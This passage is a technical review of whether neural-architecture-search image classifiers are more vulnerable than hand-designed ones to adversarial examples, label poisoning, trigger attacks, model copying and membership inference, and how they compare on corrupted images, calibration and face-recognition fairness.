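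Shared weaknesses matter because many products contain related networks. A company might use two classifiers and accept an image only if both agree. If each fails on 10% of attacked images and the failures are independent, both fail on 1%, but if they fail on the same images, the second classifier adds no protection.

Adversarial examples can also transfer, meaning that an example made for one network fools another. An attacker who has no access to a product's weights can download a similar network, make adversarial examples for it and try them on the product. This is a realistic worry for EfficientNet, since many developers start from the same public weights. The count by Pang and colleagues doesn't measure transfer, because the attack made a new alteration for each network. *RobustART* (2021), a benchmark of architectures and training techniques on ImageNet, found that attacks transferred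 best between networks of the same broad type. Using two different types of network should therefore give more protection than using two variants of the same type.

### AutoAttack, vision transformers and adversarial training

*RobustART* also addresses several weaknesses of the earlier comparisons. It covers 44 off-the-shelf architectures and more than 1,200 networks from NAS, uses matched training settings for its comparisons, and includes AutoAttack. Its networks include ResNets, EfficientNet, MobileNetV3 and vision transformers. The transformers did best under AutoAttack, but the earlier studies compared only convolutional networks. For someone choosing an architecture today, whether it is a convolutional network or a transformer may matter more than whether an algorithm or a person designed it.

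Two studies from 2024 adversarially trained architectures before attacking them. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) did this for the distinct cells of NAS-Bench-201 on three datasets. This took 107,000 GPU-hours (about 4,460 GPU-days), more than the whole AmoebaNet search. The benchmark lets researchers compare cells within one search space, but it has no separate group of hand-designed networks and no vision transformers.

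*Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (2024) gives every architecture the same adversarial training, with seven-step PGD, and then tests it with AutoAttack. The new method's networks were significantly more robust than those of competing methods, and their clean accuracy was similar to the best of them. Because the new method searched for robustness from the start, the result doesn't show how networks like NASNet, which came from a search for accuracy alone, would perform under the same test.

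Pang and colleagues applied adversarial training, using seven-step PGD at ε = 8/255, to their CIFAR-10 networks and repeated the untargeted attack. Some searched networks, including DARTS, were then about as accurate and robust as the hand-designed ones. Others, such as DrNAS, were worse on both measures. A network's robustness without a defence is therefore a poor guide to how well it will perform with one, and anyone who plans to use adversarial training should compare architectures after applying it.

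## Whether search favours networks that are easy to attack

Pang and colleagues trace the weakness of searched networks to the way a search scores its candidates:

1. Training every candidate to the end takes too much computation, so most searches score them early.
2. Early scores favour architectures with high trainability, meaning that they reach a low loss soon after training starts.
3. Such architectures tend to have a smooth loss and a low gradient variance, two properties that make the gradient a reliable guide for training.
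4. An attacker also follows a gradient, so the same properties make the network easier to attack.

If this is right, the weakness is a side effect of saving computation. The evidence is good for the first half of the argument but much weaker for the second.

### Fast learners have wide, shallow cells

The idea that searches pick networks that learn quickly comes from Shu, Wang and Cai (2019), in *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*. They define a cell's depth as the number of connections on the longest path from its inputs to its output. Its width is roughly the number of channels in the nodes that take their input directly from the cell's inputs. Cells from popular searches, including DARTS and AmoebaNet, tended to be among the widest and shallowest that their search spaces allow.

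Shu and colleagues then rewired these cells at random, keeping the operations the same, and trained the resulting networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The original DARTS cell learned fastest and most steadily, and its variants learned more slowly the deeper and narrower they were. At ten times the usual learning rate, one of the deeper variants failed to train at all. Changing the operations while keeping the wiring made almost no difference to how fast the networks learned.

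Networks that learned faster were not reliably more accurate in the end. For every cell except AmoebaNet's, some random rewirings finished with higher accuracy than the original. Shu and colleagues also rewired five searched cells into the widest, shallowest form. The error fell for all five on CIFAR-100, but it rose for four of them on CIFAR-10 and for all five on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Using early scores therefore seems to make a search favour a shape that trains quickly, whether or not it is the most accurate in the end. Researchers chose NASNet and AmoebaNet from shortlists of networks that they trained for longer, but those shortlists were based on early scores.

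### Loss smoothness and gradient variance

A loss is smooth if its gradient changes slowly. For any two settings of the weights, w and w′,

‖∇L(w) − ∇L(w′)‖ ≤ K · ‖w − w′‖

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The smaller the constant K can be, the smoother the loss. Suppose the loss has a slope of 1 in some direction. If K = 0.1, the slope is still at least 0.5 after a move of 5 units in that direction. If K = 10, it could drop to zero after a move of 0.1, so the gradient is useful only for tiny steps.

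Gradient variance measures how much the gradient differs between batches of training images:

Var(g) = the average of ‖g − ḡ‖²

Here g is the gradient for one batch and ḡ is the average over all batches. For a network with one weight, trained on two batches, gradients of 0.9 and 1.1 have an average of 1 and a variance of 0.01. Gradients of −9 and 11 also average 1, but their variance is 100, and a training step on the first batch alone moves the weight the wrong way.

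Pang and colleagues found that gradient variance before training was more than 100 times lower in the searched networks than in the hand-designed ones. During training, it grew in the searched networks but hardly changed in the hand-designed ones. To compare smoothness, they plotted how the loss changes along random directions in the weights. The loss looked flatter for two searched networks, DARTS and ENAS, than for two hand-designed ones, ResNet and DenseNet.

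The hundredfold gap is good evidence that searched networks are easy to train, but it is less relevant to attacks. Attackers target trained networks, and the gap narrowed during training. Gradient variance also measures how the gradient with respect to the weights varies across many images, while an attacker needs the gradient with respect to the pixels of one image. An attacker who has the weights can calculate that gradient exactly. One who doesn't must estimate it, but the noise in the estimate comes from the random changes used to probe the network, not from differences between training images.

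Smoothness matters more directly, as long as it is smoothness with respect to the pixels. Pang and colleagues give a theorem that a loss that is smooth in the weights is also smooth in the pixels, but the proof contains an error. One step assumes that if the squares of n numbers add up to 1, their absolute values add up to at most 1/√n. That sum is always at least 1. For example, the squares of 0.6 and 0.8 add up to 1, and the numbers themselves add up to 1.4. The two kinds of smoothness can also differ in practice. *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (2018) plotted a ResNet's loss against changes in the weights and changes in the image, and found it markedly uneven when the image varied.

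Pang and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual images, and it again looked smoother for DARTS and ENAS than for ResNet and DenseNet. However, these plots follow random directions, whereas an attacker looks for the most harmful one.

The attack results in the previous section provide another check on this explanation. If the gradient never changed, FGSM's single step and PGD's many small steps would end at the same altered image. The more damage PGD does beyond FGSM, the more the gradient must have changed along the way. On CIFAR-10, Devaguptapu and colleagues measured accuracies that were 27 to 32 points lower under PGD than under FGSM for hand-designed networks, and 48 to 55 points lower for searched ones. This suggests that the loss of the searched networks was less smooth over changes of 8/255 than that of the hand-designed ones, whereas the explanation requires it to be smoother.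 The training recipes differed in that study, so the result may not apply to the networks that Pang and colleagues trained. Running both attacks on those networks would test whether it does.

### Mislabelled data, triggers, copying and membership

Pang and colleagues also tested four other kinds of attack, and the searched networks generally did worse.

Poisoning the training data with wrong labels reduced the searched networks' accuracy more than that of the hand-designed networks. With random labels on 20% of the CIFAR-100 training images, the searched networks lost about four points more than the hand-designed ones, and the difference grew with the share of wrong labels. Pang and colleagues think this is because a network that learns easily also learns the wrong labels easily.

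In a trigger attack, someone tampers with a network so that it behaves normally until a certain pattern appears in the image. On CIFAR-10, the attack worked almost every time on most of the networks found by search. It lowered their accuracy on ordinary images by less than three percentage points, so their owner might not notice. Other researchers have shown that an architecture can itself contain a hidden weakness that retraining the network from scratch does not remove.

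An outsider can also use a classifier's answers to train a copy of it. Pang and colleagues measured how closely copies matched their originals by cross-entropy, where lower means closer. When the copy was a DenseNet, cross-entropy was 1.05 for an original found by ENAS and 1.12 for one found by DARTS, compared with 1.25 for another DenseNet and 1.51 for a ResNet. When the copy was a ResNet, all four values were between 1.26 and 1.29, so the original's architecture hardly mattered. Cross-entropy also falls when the original gives more confident answers, even if the copy is no better, which may explain part of the difference.

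Membership inference means working out whether a particular image was in the training data, which is a privacy risk if the images are, say, medical scans. The score is the chance that the attack rates a random training image as more likely to be in the training set than a random image from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5. On CIFAR-100, attacks on the hand-designed networks scored close to 0.5, and attacks on the searched ones scored over 0.05 higher on average. The hand-designed networks leaked more only on the shrunken ImageNet. Pang and colleagues suggest that networks overfit more on this harder dataset. Overfitting is a different cause from trainability and could also contribute to the results on the other datasets.

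In the trigger and membership tests, the one randomly sampled network behaved differently from the nine found by search. Pang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the weakness comes from the architectures that searches select. That is plausible, but a single random network is very little evidence.

### An attempt to repair DARTS

If wide, shallow cells and skip connections cause the weakness, changing them should reduce it. Pang and colleagues tested this by making one DARTS cell deeper, replacing the skip connections in another with 3×3 convolutions, and making both changes to a third. The table gives results on CIFAR-10, with the same easy and hard targets as in their main comparison.

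| Cell | PGD success, easy target | PGD success, hard target | Trigger success | Membership score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DARTS | 100.0% | 86.7% | 99.9% | 0.562 |
| Deeper | 88.3% | 72.7% | 90.4% | 0.534 |
| No skip connections | 93.0% | 75.0% | 98.8% | 0.531 |
| Both changes | 82.0% | 65.6% | 84.2% | 0.527 |

Both changes helped against all these attacks, and together they lowered the success rate for the hard target by 21 points. The networks also became harder to copy, mainly because of the added depth.

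Mislabelled data, however, did more damage to the changed networks, especially the deeper ones. This counts against the explanation as well as the repair. If networks that train quickly are damaged because they fit wrong labels easily, networks that train more slowly should be damaged less. Pang and colleagues suggest that a deeper cell also has more trouble fitting the correct labels. That may be true, but then trainability could make the damage either larger or smaller, so it no longer predicts which networks will be damaged most.

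PGD's lower success rates are also ambiguous. PGD was as short here as in the main comparison, so the changed networks may have fewer adversarial examples, or their gradients may just be harder to follow. Pang and colleagues themselves argue that a less trainable cell is safer because its gradient is less useful to an attacker. Some failed defences worked in the same way. Eustratiadis (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, describes defences that confuse attackers with a noisy loss and defeats them by smoothing it. AutoAttack would help to tell real robustness from a gradient that is hard to follow.

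Each variant is also a single cell, and replacing a skip connection with a convolution adds weights, so the table can't separate the effect of wiring from that of size. Jung and colleagues controlled for size on NAS-Bench-201 by comparing 408 cells with exactly two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions, which all have the same number of weights. Average accuracy across their attacks ranged from 21% to 40%. Most of the 20 best cells placed one convolution after the other, which supports making cells deeper. A skip connection from the cell's input to its output did no harm as long as it ran alongside stacked convolutions.

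Mok, Na and colleagues (2021) found nearly the reverse with *AdvRush*, a search for robust networks in the DARTS space. Their robust cells generally had fewer skip connections and pooling operations, but robustness had no clear relation to width or depth. The comparison included only a dozen cells, so a moderate effect of depth could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Random cells from the same space

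Random cells offer a more direct test because they come from the same search space but no search has selected them. Devaguptapu and colleagues sampled cells from the DARTS space, trained them by the standard DARTS procedure and attacked them with PGD at ε = 8/255. They also built ensembles of several small networks of random cells, with a simple extra network to combine their outputs. Each ensemble had 20 cells in total, the same as a normal DARTS network, and they attacked it as a single network.

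| CIFAR-10 networks | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DARTS, P-DARTS and PC-DARTS | 97.0–97.1% | 7.1–9.8% |
| Random cells, four runs | 95.6% | 14.5% (±4.7) |
| Ensembles of random cells, four runs | 93.8% | 21.7% (±0.4) |
| Five hand-designed networks | 93.5–94.8% | 20.0–26.2% |

Random cells kept more accuracy under attack than searched ones, so Devaguptapu and colleagues conclude that the search space does not cause the weakness and that better search algorithms could find robust networks in it.

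Four runs are too few to be sure of the difference. If ±4.7 is the standard deviation, the 95% confidence interval for the average random cell runs from about 7% to 22%, and all three searched networks fall inside it.

Even if the averages are right, the search space may still make networks easier to attack. The hand-designed networks averaged 23.6% under PGD and the three searched ones 8.7%, a gap of about 15 points. Random cells averaged about 6 points more than the searched networks and 9 fewer than the hand-designed ones. Most of the gap therefore remains without any search, and must come from the search space, the training recipe or both.

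Clean accuracy is another possible explanation, since robustness rises down the table almost exactly as clean accuracy falls. The random cells were about 1.5 points less accurate than the searched ones and had fewer weights on average. Each small network in an ensemble also trained for less time, because the networks shared the 600 epochs that a single DARTS network gets. The CIFAR-100 results suggest that clean accuracy isn't the whole explanation, but a fair test of the search would have to compare equally accurate searched and random cells.

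Because the ensembles' spread is small, someone who builds one is much less likely to end up with an unusually weak network. The ensembles still misclassified 78% of images under PGD, and their clean accuracy was three points lower than that of the searched networks.

### Can a smooth loss also protect a network?

Pang and colleagues see smoothness as a help to attackers, but AdvRush looks for architectures whose loss is smooth around the image because Mok and colleagues consider this protective. Both can be right, because smoothness is only one of two things that determine how much an attack raises the loss. For a small change δ to an image x,

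L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient and the matrix H describes how the loss curves. A smooth loss has a small H, but its gradient can still be large. Here are three invented networks in which an attacker raises one pixel value by 8:

| Network | Slope | Curvature | Increase from slope | Increase from curvature | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 0.01 | 4.0 | 0.32 | 4.32 |
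| B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

B and C have the same slope, but C is safer because its loss curves less, which is the case AdvRush relies on. A is as smooth as C, but its loss rises six times as much because it is steep. Its gradient also stays accurate over the whole step, so even a simple attack can cause this rise. Pang and colleagues' explanation fits networks like A, but to support it they would need evidence that searched networks are steep as well as smooth, and they measured only smoothness.

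In real networks, the slope can outweigh the curvature. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, compared the two in five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 by changing the last layer's inputs rather than the image's pixels. For a change of 0.1%, the increase from the slope was typically about ten times as large as an upper estimate of the increase from curvature. At 1%, the two were about equal.

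Training doesn't remove the slope, because it only brings the average gradient over all images close to zero. Suppose a training set contains the same picture three times, labelled "cat" twice and "dog" once. The best a network can do is give "cat" a probability of two thirds. The gradients for the three copies then cancel out, but none of them is zero. Opazo uses an example of this kind to show an error in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2026). The paper's formula for a guaranteed level of robustness leaves out the slope, and in Opazo's example the loss rises by more than 210 times the amount the formula allows.

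Where the loss is smooth also matters. Walter and colleagues found that adversarial examples often lie in large, flat regions where the network is confidently wrong. An attack that reaches such a region has already succeeded, and the flatness only makes the wrong answer more stable. Smoothness close to the original image is therefore a better guide to small attacks than to large ones. This fits Jung and colleagues' finding that measures of slope and curvature tracked robustness at small epsilons but not at larger ones.

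Smoothness alone is therefore a poor sign of how robust a network is. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Through Loss Landscape Geometries* (2019) found that a normally trained network had the smoothest loss, while adversarially trained networks had rougher losses and were more robust. But when Eustratiadis plotted the losses of the nine highest-ranked CIFAR-10 defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, all nine losses were smooth.

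### How to isolate the effect of early scoring

A search for accuracy can miss robust networks even when it scores only fully trained candidates. Jung and colleagues ran aging evolution on NAS-Bench-201, scoring each cell by its accuracy after full training. The cells it found kept only about 18% accuracy under APGD at ε = 1/255. Three other search methods did about the same, while the most robust cell in the space kept 54.0%. Scoring candidates before they are fully trained can't explain that gap, although it might widen it.

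To test whether search favours networks that are easy to attack, researchers could run the same search many times in the same space, changing only when it scores the candidates. Half of the runs would use accuracy after a few epochs and the other half accuracy after full training. Researchers would then fully train all the selected cells in the same way and test them against the same strong attack, such as AutoAttack. A third group of random cells would serve as a baseline without search. Comparisons between the groups should use cells with nearly equal clean accuracy.

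If Pang and colleagues are right, the cells scored early will be less robust than those scored late. If those two groups are equally robust but less robust than the random cells, selection for accuracy is the cause, regardless of when the scoring takes place. If all three groups are about equally robust, the cause of any weakness is more likely to be the search space or the training recipe.

NAS-Bench-201 is a good place to start because Jung and colleagues have already attacked every distinct cell in it, so most of the experiment would be looking up results. But its cells are small and leave little room for differences in width and depth, which the DARTS space would test better. With 20 cells in each of the three groups and about 1.5 GPU-days to train each network, the final training would take around 90 GPU-days, far less than the original NASNet search.

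## Errors on ordinary images: corruption, new data, confidence and groups of people

Most of a classifier's errors in everyday use involve no attacker. More accurate networks tend to make fewer errors, even on difficult images, so a fair test compares searched and hand-designed networks of similar clean accuracy.

### New photographs of the same categories

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected new photographs from Flickr, paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed the named object, and kept ten per category, or 10,000 in all. They tested 67 published classifiers on the new set, including NASNet and PNASNet.

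Nearly all the convolutional networks lost between 10 and 14 percentage points, but their order hardly changed. The old accuracy predicts the new one almost along a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A network that scores 75% on the old images should score about 63% on the new ones, and one that scores 80% should score 68.6%, so a five-point lead grows slightly.

This matters for NAS because researchers have reused ImageNet's public validation images for years and may have chosen designs that happen to suit them. The largest NASNet lost less accuracy on the new images than any other convolutional network tested. If progress had come from such choices, the newest networks should have lost the most. NASNet's search scored candidates on CIFAR-10, though, so the result is less reassuring about searches that score candidates on ImageNet itself. The test did not include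 EfficientNet, which came out a few months later.

The last column here is the difference between each network's new accuracy and the accuracy that the line predicts:

| Network | Architecture | Old images | New images | Difference from the line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PNASNet-5, largest | searched | 82.7% | 72.1% | +0.5 |
| NASNet-A, largest | searched | 82.5% | 72.2% | +0.8 |
| SENet | hand-designed | 81.3% | 70.5% | +0.5 |
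| Inception-ResNet V2 | hand-designed | 80.4% | 69.7% | +0.7 |
| ResNet-152 | hand-designed | 78.3% | 67.0% | +0.3 |
| ResNet-50 | hand-designed | 76.1% | 63.3% | −1.0 |
| NASNet-A, phone size | searched | 74.1% | 61.6% | −0.5 |
| PNASNet, phone size | searched | 74.1% | 60.9% | −1.2 |
| MobileNet | hand-designed | 71.0% | 57.4% | −1.2 |

The large searched networks are slightly above the line and the phone-sized ones slightly below it, but hand-designed networks of similar accuracy show the same pattern. The line itself may explain part of this, since Recht and colleagues got a better fit with a gentle curve. Chance also plays a part, because an accuracy measured on 10,000 images can easily be off by almost a point. Two public copies of the phone-sized NASNet differ by 0.1 points on the old images and 0.8 on the new ones. That is about as large as any gap in the table between searched and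 hand-designed networks of similar accuracy.

Recht and colleagues think every network lost so much accuracy because the new images are slightly harder. Their evidence is that small changes in how they chose the images had large effects. When they built another version of the test set from the ten images per category that the workers had selected most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original images, instead of 11.8 points lower.

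They also built new test images for CIFAR-10 and found a similar line, with a steeper slope of 1.69. An adversarially trained network fell almost exactly on this line, so its resistance to attacks gave it no extra accuracy on new photographs. The attack results for searched networks are therefore a poor guide to their accuracy on new data.

### Corrupted images

ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet's validation images with artificial damage, such as blur, pixelation or heavy JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) tests 326 pretrained classifiers on it. The paper divides each network's accuracy on the damaged images by its accuracy on clean ones, so a network that falls from 80% to 48% keeps 60% of its accuracy. It calculates the same kind of score for five sets of unusual images, including artworks, sketches and silhouettes.

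Here are some of their results at two levels of clean accuracy. ResNeXt-101 is a hand-designed relative of ResNet.

| Network | Architecture | Clean accuracy | Kept on ImageNet-C | Kept on unusual images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MobileNetV2 | hand-designed | 72% | 44% | 50% |
| MnasNet | searched | 73% | 45% | 51% |
| ResNet-34 | hand-designed | 73% | 52% | 55% |
| MobileNetV3-Large | searched, then edited by hand | 74% | 52% | 58% |
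| DenseNet-121 | hand-designed | 74% | 54% | 51% |
| NASNet-A, largest | searched | 83% | 68% | 55% |
| EfficientNet-B5 | searched, then scaled by rule | 83% | 55% | 59% |
| ConvNeXt-T | hand-designed | 83% | 65% | 60% |
| ResNeXt-101 | hand-designed | 83% | 69% | 61% |

There is no consistent gap between searched and hand-designed networks. MnasNet is close to MobileNetV2, whose building blocks it borrows, and MobileNetV3 is close to ResNet-34. On ImageNet-C, NASNet-A falls between the two hand-designed networks of the same accuracy, but it does somewhat worse than both on unusual images.

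EfficientNet-B5 looks like an exception, but I wouldn't put much weight on it.

The EfficientNet networks from B0 to B7 keep 77%, 63%, 60%, 53%, 56%, 55%, 59% and 67% of their accuracy when tested on ImageNet-C, and there is no obvious reason for the smallest to keep the most. In the same study, a ResNet-50 trained for 600 epochs with the newer recipe from *ResNet strikes back* keeps only 5%, compared with 51% for an ordinary ResNet-50. That would mean about 4% accuracy on ImageNet-C, which looks more like a fault in the test than a real effect of training.

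The difference between convolutional networks and transformers is more consistent. Hesse and colleagues compared 46 of each, matched in size, and both groups averaged 81% accuracy on clean images. The transformers kept 69% of that accuracy on ImageNet-C, and the convolutional networks kept 62%. On unusual images, the transformers kept 62% and the convolutional networks 54%.

### Photographs that fooled a ResNet

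ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that were chosen because a ResNet-50 gets them wrong, although people can classify them correctly. This makes it a poor way to compare searched networks with hand-designed ones. A ResNet-50 is bound to score badly, and its close relatives probably share some of its mistakes, so a searched network could beat them all without being more robust in general.

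Hesse and colleagues did not use ImageNet-A. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) used it, but none of the seven model families in its main comparison came from NAS. Neither study therefore directly compares searched networks with others on these photographs. A fairer dataset would include images misclassified by a searched network as well as images misclassified by a ResNet.

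### Changing the training and keeping the architecture

EfficientNet is useful for separating architecture from training because researchers have retrained it with new methods and left its layout alone. One of these methods is Noisy Student:

1. Train an EfficientNet, the teacher, on the labelled ImageNet photographs.
2. Use the teacher to label a collection of 300 million other images.
3. Train a second EfficientNet, the student, on both sets. Make the task harder by altering the images and randomly switching off parts of the network.
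4. Make the student the new teacher and repeat.

Hesse and colleagues tested public versions of these networks next to ordinary ones:

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Kept on ImageNet-C | Kept on unusual images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ordinary | 78% | 77% (doubtful) | 60% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Noisy Student | 79% | 57% | 66% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | ordinary | 79% | 63% | 58% |
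| EfficientNet-B1 | Noisy Student | 81% | 62% | 72% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | ordinary | 81% | 60% | 63% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | Noisy Student | 82% | 64% | 72% |
| EfficientNet-B6 | ordinary | 84% | 59% | 55% |
| EfficientNet-B6 | Noisy Student | 86% | 77% | 83% |

Retraining helped all four networks on unusual images, and B6 gained 28 points. The networks with 83% clean accuracy in the earlier table differ by only six points on this measure, although their architectures have little in common. The results on ImageNet-C are less consistent, but B6's accuracy there rose from about 50% to 66%. Some of the improvement comes from the 300 million extra images, which are not used to train an ordinary EfficientNet.

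The study also ranks all 326 networks by a combined score. It calculates how many standard deviations a network is above the mean on each of nine qualities, then takes a weighted average. The ordinary B6 scores 0.27 and the largest NASNet-A scores 0.19. B6 trained with Noisy Student scores 0.94 and ranks fifth.

Hesse and colleagues conclude that training on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled images generally makes networks less robust to corruption. Their table is weak evidence for this, because several ResNets and ResNeXts trained in a similar way are listed as keeping only 5–8% of their accuracy, which is as hard to believe as the figure for the retrained ResNet-50.

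AdvProp, another training method that researchers applied to EfficientNet, adds adversarial examples to the training images. In 11 pairs of networks in *Beyond Accuracy*, ordinary adversarial training lowered average clean accuracy from 82% to 74% and did not raise the share of accuracy kept on ImageNet-C (62%, against 66% without it). AdvProp reduces the loss of clean accuracy by using separate normalisation settings, which rescale the values inside the network, for clean and adversarial images. It made EfficientNet more accurate on both clean and corrupted images, again with the same architecture.

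### Confidence and calibration

A hospital might let a classifier handle the scans it is confident about and send the rest to a doctor. This works only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the test images into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence with the accuracy in each bin:

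ECE = Σ (images in bin / all images) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Here is an invented example with 100 images and three bins:

| Bin | Images | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low confidence | 20 | 45% | 10 | 50% | 5 points |
| Medium | 30 | 70% | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
| High | 50 | 96% | 45 | 90% | 6 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 7 points, or 0.07. Overall, the network's average confidence is 78% and its accuracy is 73%, a difference of only five points. The ECE is larger because the network is underconfident in the low bin and overconfident in the other two, and these errors don't cancel out in the formula.

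*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that calibration had got worse as networks became more accurate, and that a simple remedy, temperature scaling, often works best. Temperature scaling divides all of a network's scores by one number, the temperature, before the softmax. If two categories have scores of 2 and 0, the softmax gives the higher one a confidence of 88%. With a temperature of 2, the scores become 1 and 0, and the confidence falls to 73%. The order of the categories stays the same, so accuracy does too. Researchers choose the temperature using images held back from training.

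Minderer and colleagues found that the trend towards worse calibration had not continued. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, a network that uses neither convolution nor attention, were among both the most accurate and the best calibrated models in their study. Their calibration also got worse more slowly as corruption increased. Neither model size nor the amount of pretraining data fully explained the differences between families. For one ResNet-based model, the ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185 with both 1.3 million and 300 million pretraining images. Minderer and colleagues conclude that architecture has a major influence on calibration. An architecture search could therefore affect calibration even if calibration isn't one of its objectives.

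*Beyond Accuracy* comes closest to a direct comparison, and its searched networks are neither clearly better nor clearly worse calibrated than its hand-designed ones. Its calibration score combines ECE with a related measure, so scores can be compared only within the study. Lower is better. The largest NASNet-A scores 0.0029. Among hand-designed networks with the same 83% accuracy, LeViT-384, a transformer, scores 0.0023 and ResNeXt-101 scores 0.0196. Among smaller networks, the searched MnasNet scores 0.0022 and the hand-designed ResNet-34 scores 0.0020.

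Training probably has a bigger effect. MnasNet's calibration scores at its four widths, from narrowest to widest, are 0.0041, 0.0185, 0.0022 and 0.0187. Width would not make calibration jump back and forth like that. ShuffleNetV2, a hand-designed phone network, has a similar jump, from 0.0031 at its standard width to 0.0143 at 1.5 times that width. These jumps probably occur because the public weights for different sizes come from different training recipes.

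The ECE also depends on the number of bins. With more bins, each has fewer images, so its measured accuracy is noisier, which raises the ECE. This affects less accurate networks more. In one set of ResNets, Minderer and colleagues found that the more accurate networks could look either better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins. A small difference in ECE between a searched network and a less accurate hand-designed one is therefore weak evidence that either is better calibrated.

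Even a real difference in calibration may matter less than a difference in accuracy. Minderer and colleagues compared a large ResNet with a small one when each could decline to classify an image for a fixed penalty. The large network's error rate was eight percentage points lower, but its ECE was 0.009 higher. It still had the lower total penalty unless the networks declined more than 70% of the images.

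### Calibration inside a search space

Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, measured the calibration of 117,702 trained networks from NATS-Bench. These were the 6,466 distinct cells of NAS-Bench-201 and 32,768 architectures that differ only in layer width, each trained on three datasets. All of them belong to the search space, so the study compares architectures within that space rather than searched networks with hand-designed ones.

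Its most important result for NAS is that good calibration doesn't transfer between datasets. The ranking of cells by ECE on CIFAR-10 was only weakly related to their ranking on CIFAR-100 and unrelated to their ranking on a shrunken ImageNet. Among the 1,000 most accurate cells, the correlation between CIFAR-10 and the shrunken ImageNet was negative. CIFAR-10 works reasonably well as a stand-in for ImageNet when comparing accuracy, but it would therefore not work for calibration.

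Temperature scaling, the standard remedy for poor calibration, makes such a search harder to justify. Tao and colleagues found almost no correlation between a cell's ECE on CIFAR-10 before scaling and its ECE afterwards. A search that rewarded low ECE before scaling would therefore select for an advantage that scaling largely removes.

Tao and colleagues found that among cells with more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the more accurate ones tended to be better calibrated, although the pattern vanished when they included weaker cells. As the number of filters per layer rose from 8 to 64, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from about 3% to 8% on the harder, shrunken ImageNet but changed only modestly on CIFAR-10. A search that widens its networks to gain accuracy could therefore make them more overconfident, so it would be sensible to check calibration again after enlarging a cell.

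### Groups of people

Hesse and colleagues found that more accurate networks also perform more evenly across ImageNet's categories. But those categories are mostly things like dog breeds and kitchen tools, so the finding doesn't show whether a network works equally well for different groups of people.

Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, studied that question in face identification, where a system searches a gallery of images for the person in a photograph. They cite false arrests of Black men in the United States as an example of how serious the consequences of mistakes can be. The network turns each face into a list of numbers, and the system picks the gallery image whose list is closest to the photograph's. If that image shows someone else, it counts as an error.

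The main fairness measure is rank disparity. The rank of an image is the number of images of other people that are closer to it than the nearest other image of the same person, so a correct match has rank 0. Rank disparity is the difference between the average ranks for men and women. If the averages are 0.5 and 2.5, the disparity is 2. The datasets record gender as other people perceived it.

Dooley and colleagues first trained 29 existing architectures with various settings, in 355 runs on two sets of photographs, CelebA and VGGFace2. Among the reasonably accurate networks, the correlation between error and rank disparity was only 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2, so picking the most accurate network doesn't ensure a fair one. The 29 included MobileNetV3, but Dooley and colleagues did not compare searched and hand-designed networks as groups, so their results don't show whether an ordinary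 search for accuracy makes disparities larger or smaller.

They then searched for networks with both low error and low disparity. The search started from the Dual Path Network (DPN), a hand-designed network that had the lowest error on both datasets. It could replace each of the three operations in DPN's repeating block with one of nine options, which gives 9³ = 729 architectures. It also chose the loss function, the training algorithm and the learning rate.

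| Dataset | Network | Error | Rank disparity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGGFace2 | DPN | 3.56% | 0.27 |
| VGGFace2 | searched | 3.66% | 0.23 |
| CelebA | searched, version 680 | 3.22% | 1.96 |
| CelebA | searched, version 000 | 3.25% | 2.18 |
| CelebA | version 000 with flipped labels | 5.20% | 0.03 |

On VGGFace2, the search reduced the disparity by about 15%, with slightly more errors. On CelebA, version 680 reduced the disparity by about a quarter from 2.63, the lowest that Dooley and colleagues quote for an existing network.

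The paper highlights a much bigger reduction in disparity of 98.9%, from 2.63 to 0.03. That result combines the search with an older method, which randomly changes some training labels for the group that the network recognises better. The older method also raised the error of version 000 from 3.25% to 5.20%. It more than doubled the disparity of the other two searched networks on CelebA and raised their error to about 12%. Its effects vary so much between networks that the 0.03 could be mostly luck.

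Without further training, the searched networks were more accurate than the existing networks on six other collections of faces. They also had smaller disparities by race and age, although the search had considered only gender. Dooley and colleagues correctly predicted gender from the last layer's output 70% of the time with the searched VGGFace2 network and 86–91% of the time with DPNs. The searched network therefore seems to rely less on features that reveal gender.

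It's unclear how much of this comes from the architecture, because the search also changed the training settings. A fairer control would tune DPN's training settings by the same amount without changing its block. The search algorithm also made a large difference. On VGGFace2, two other algorithms found networks with disparities of 0.41 and 0.60, both worse than the unmodified DPN.

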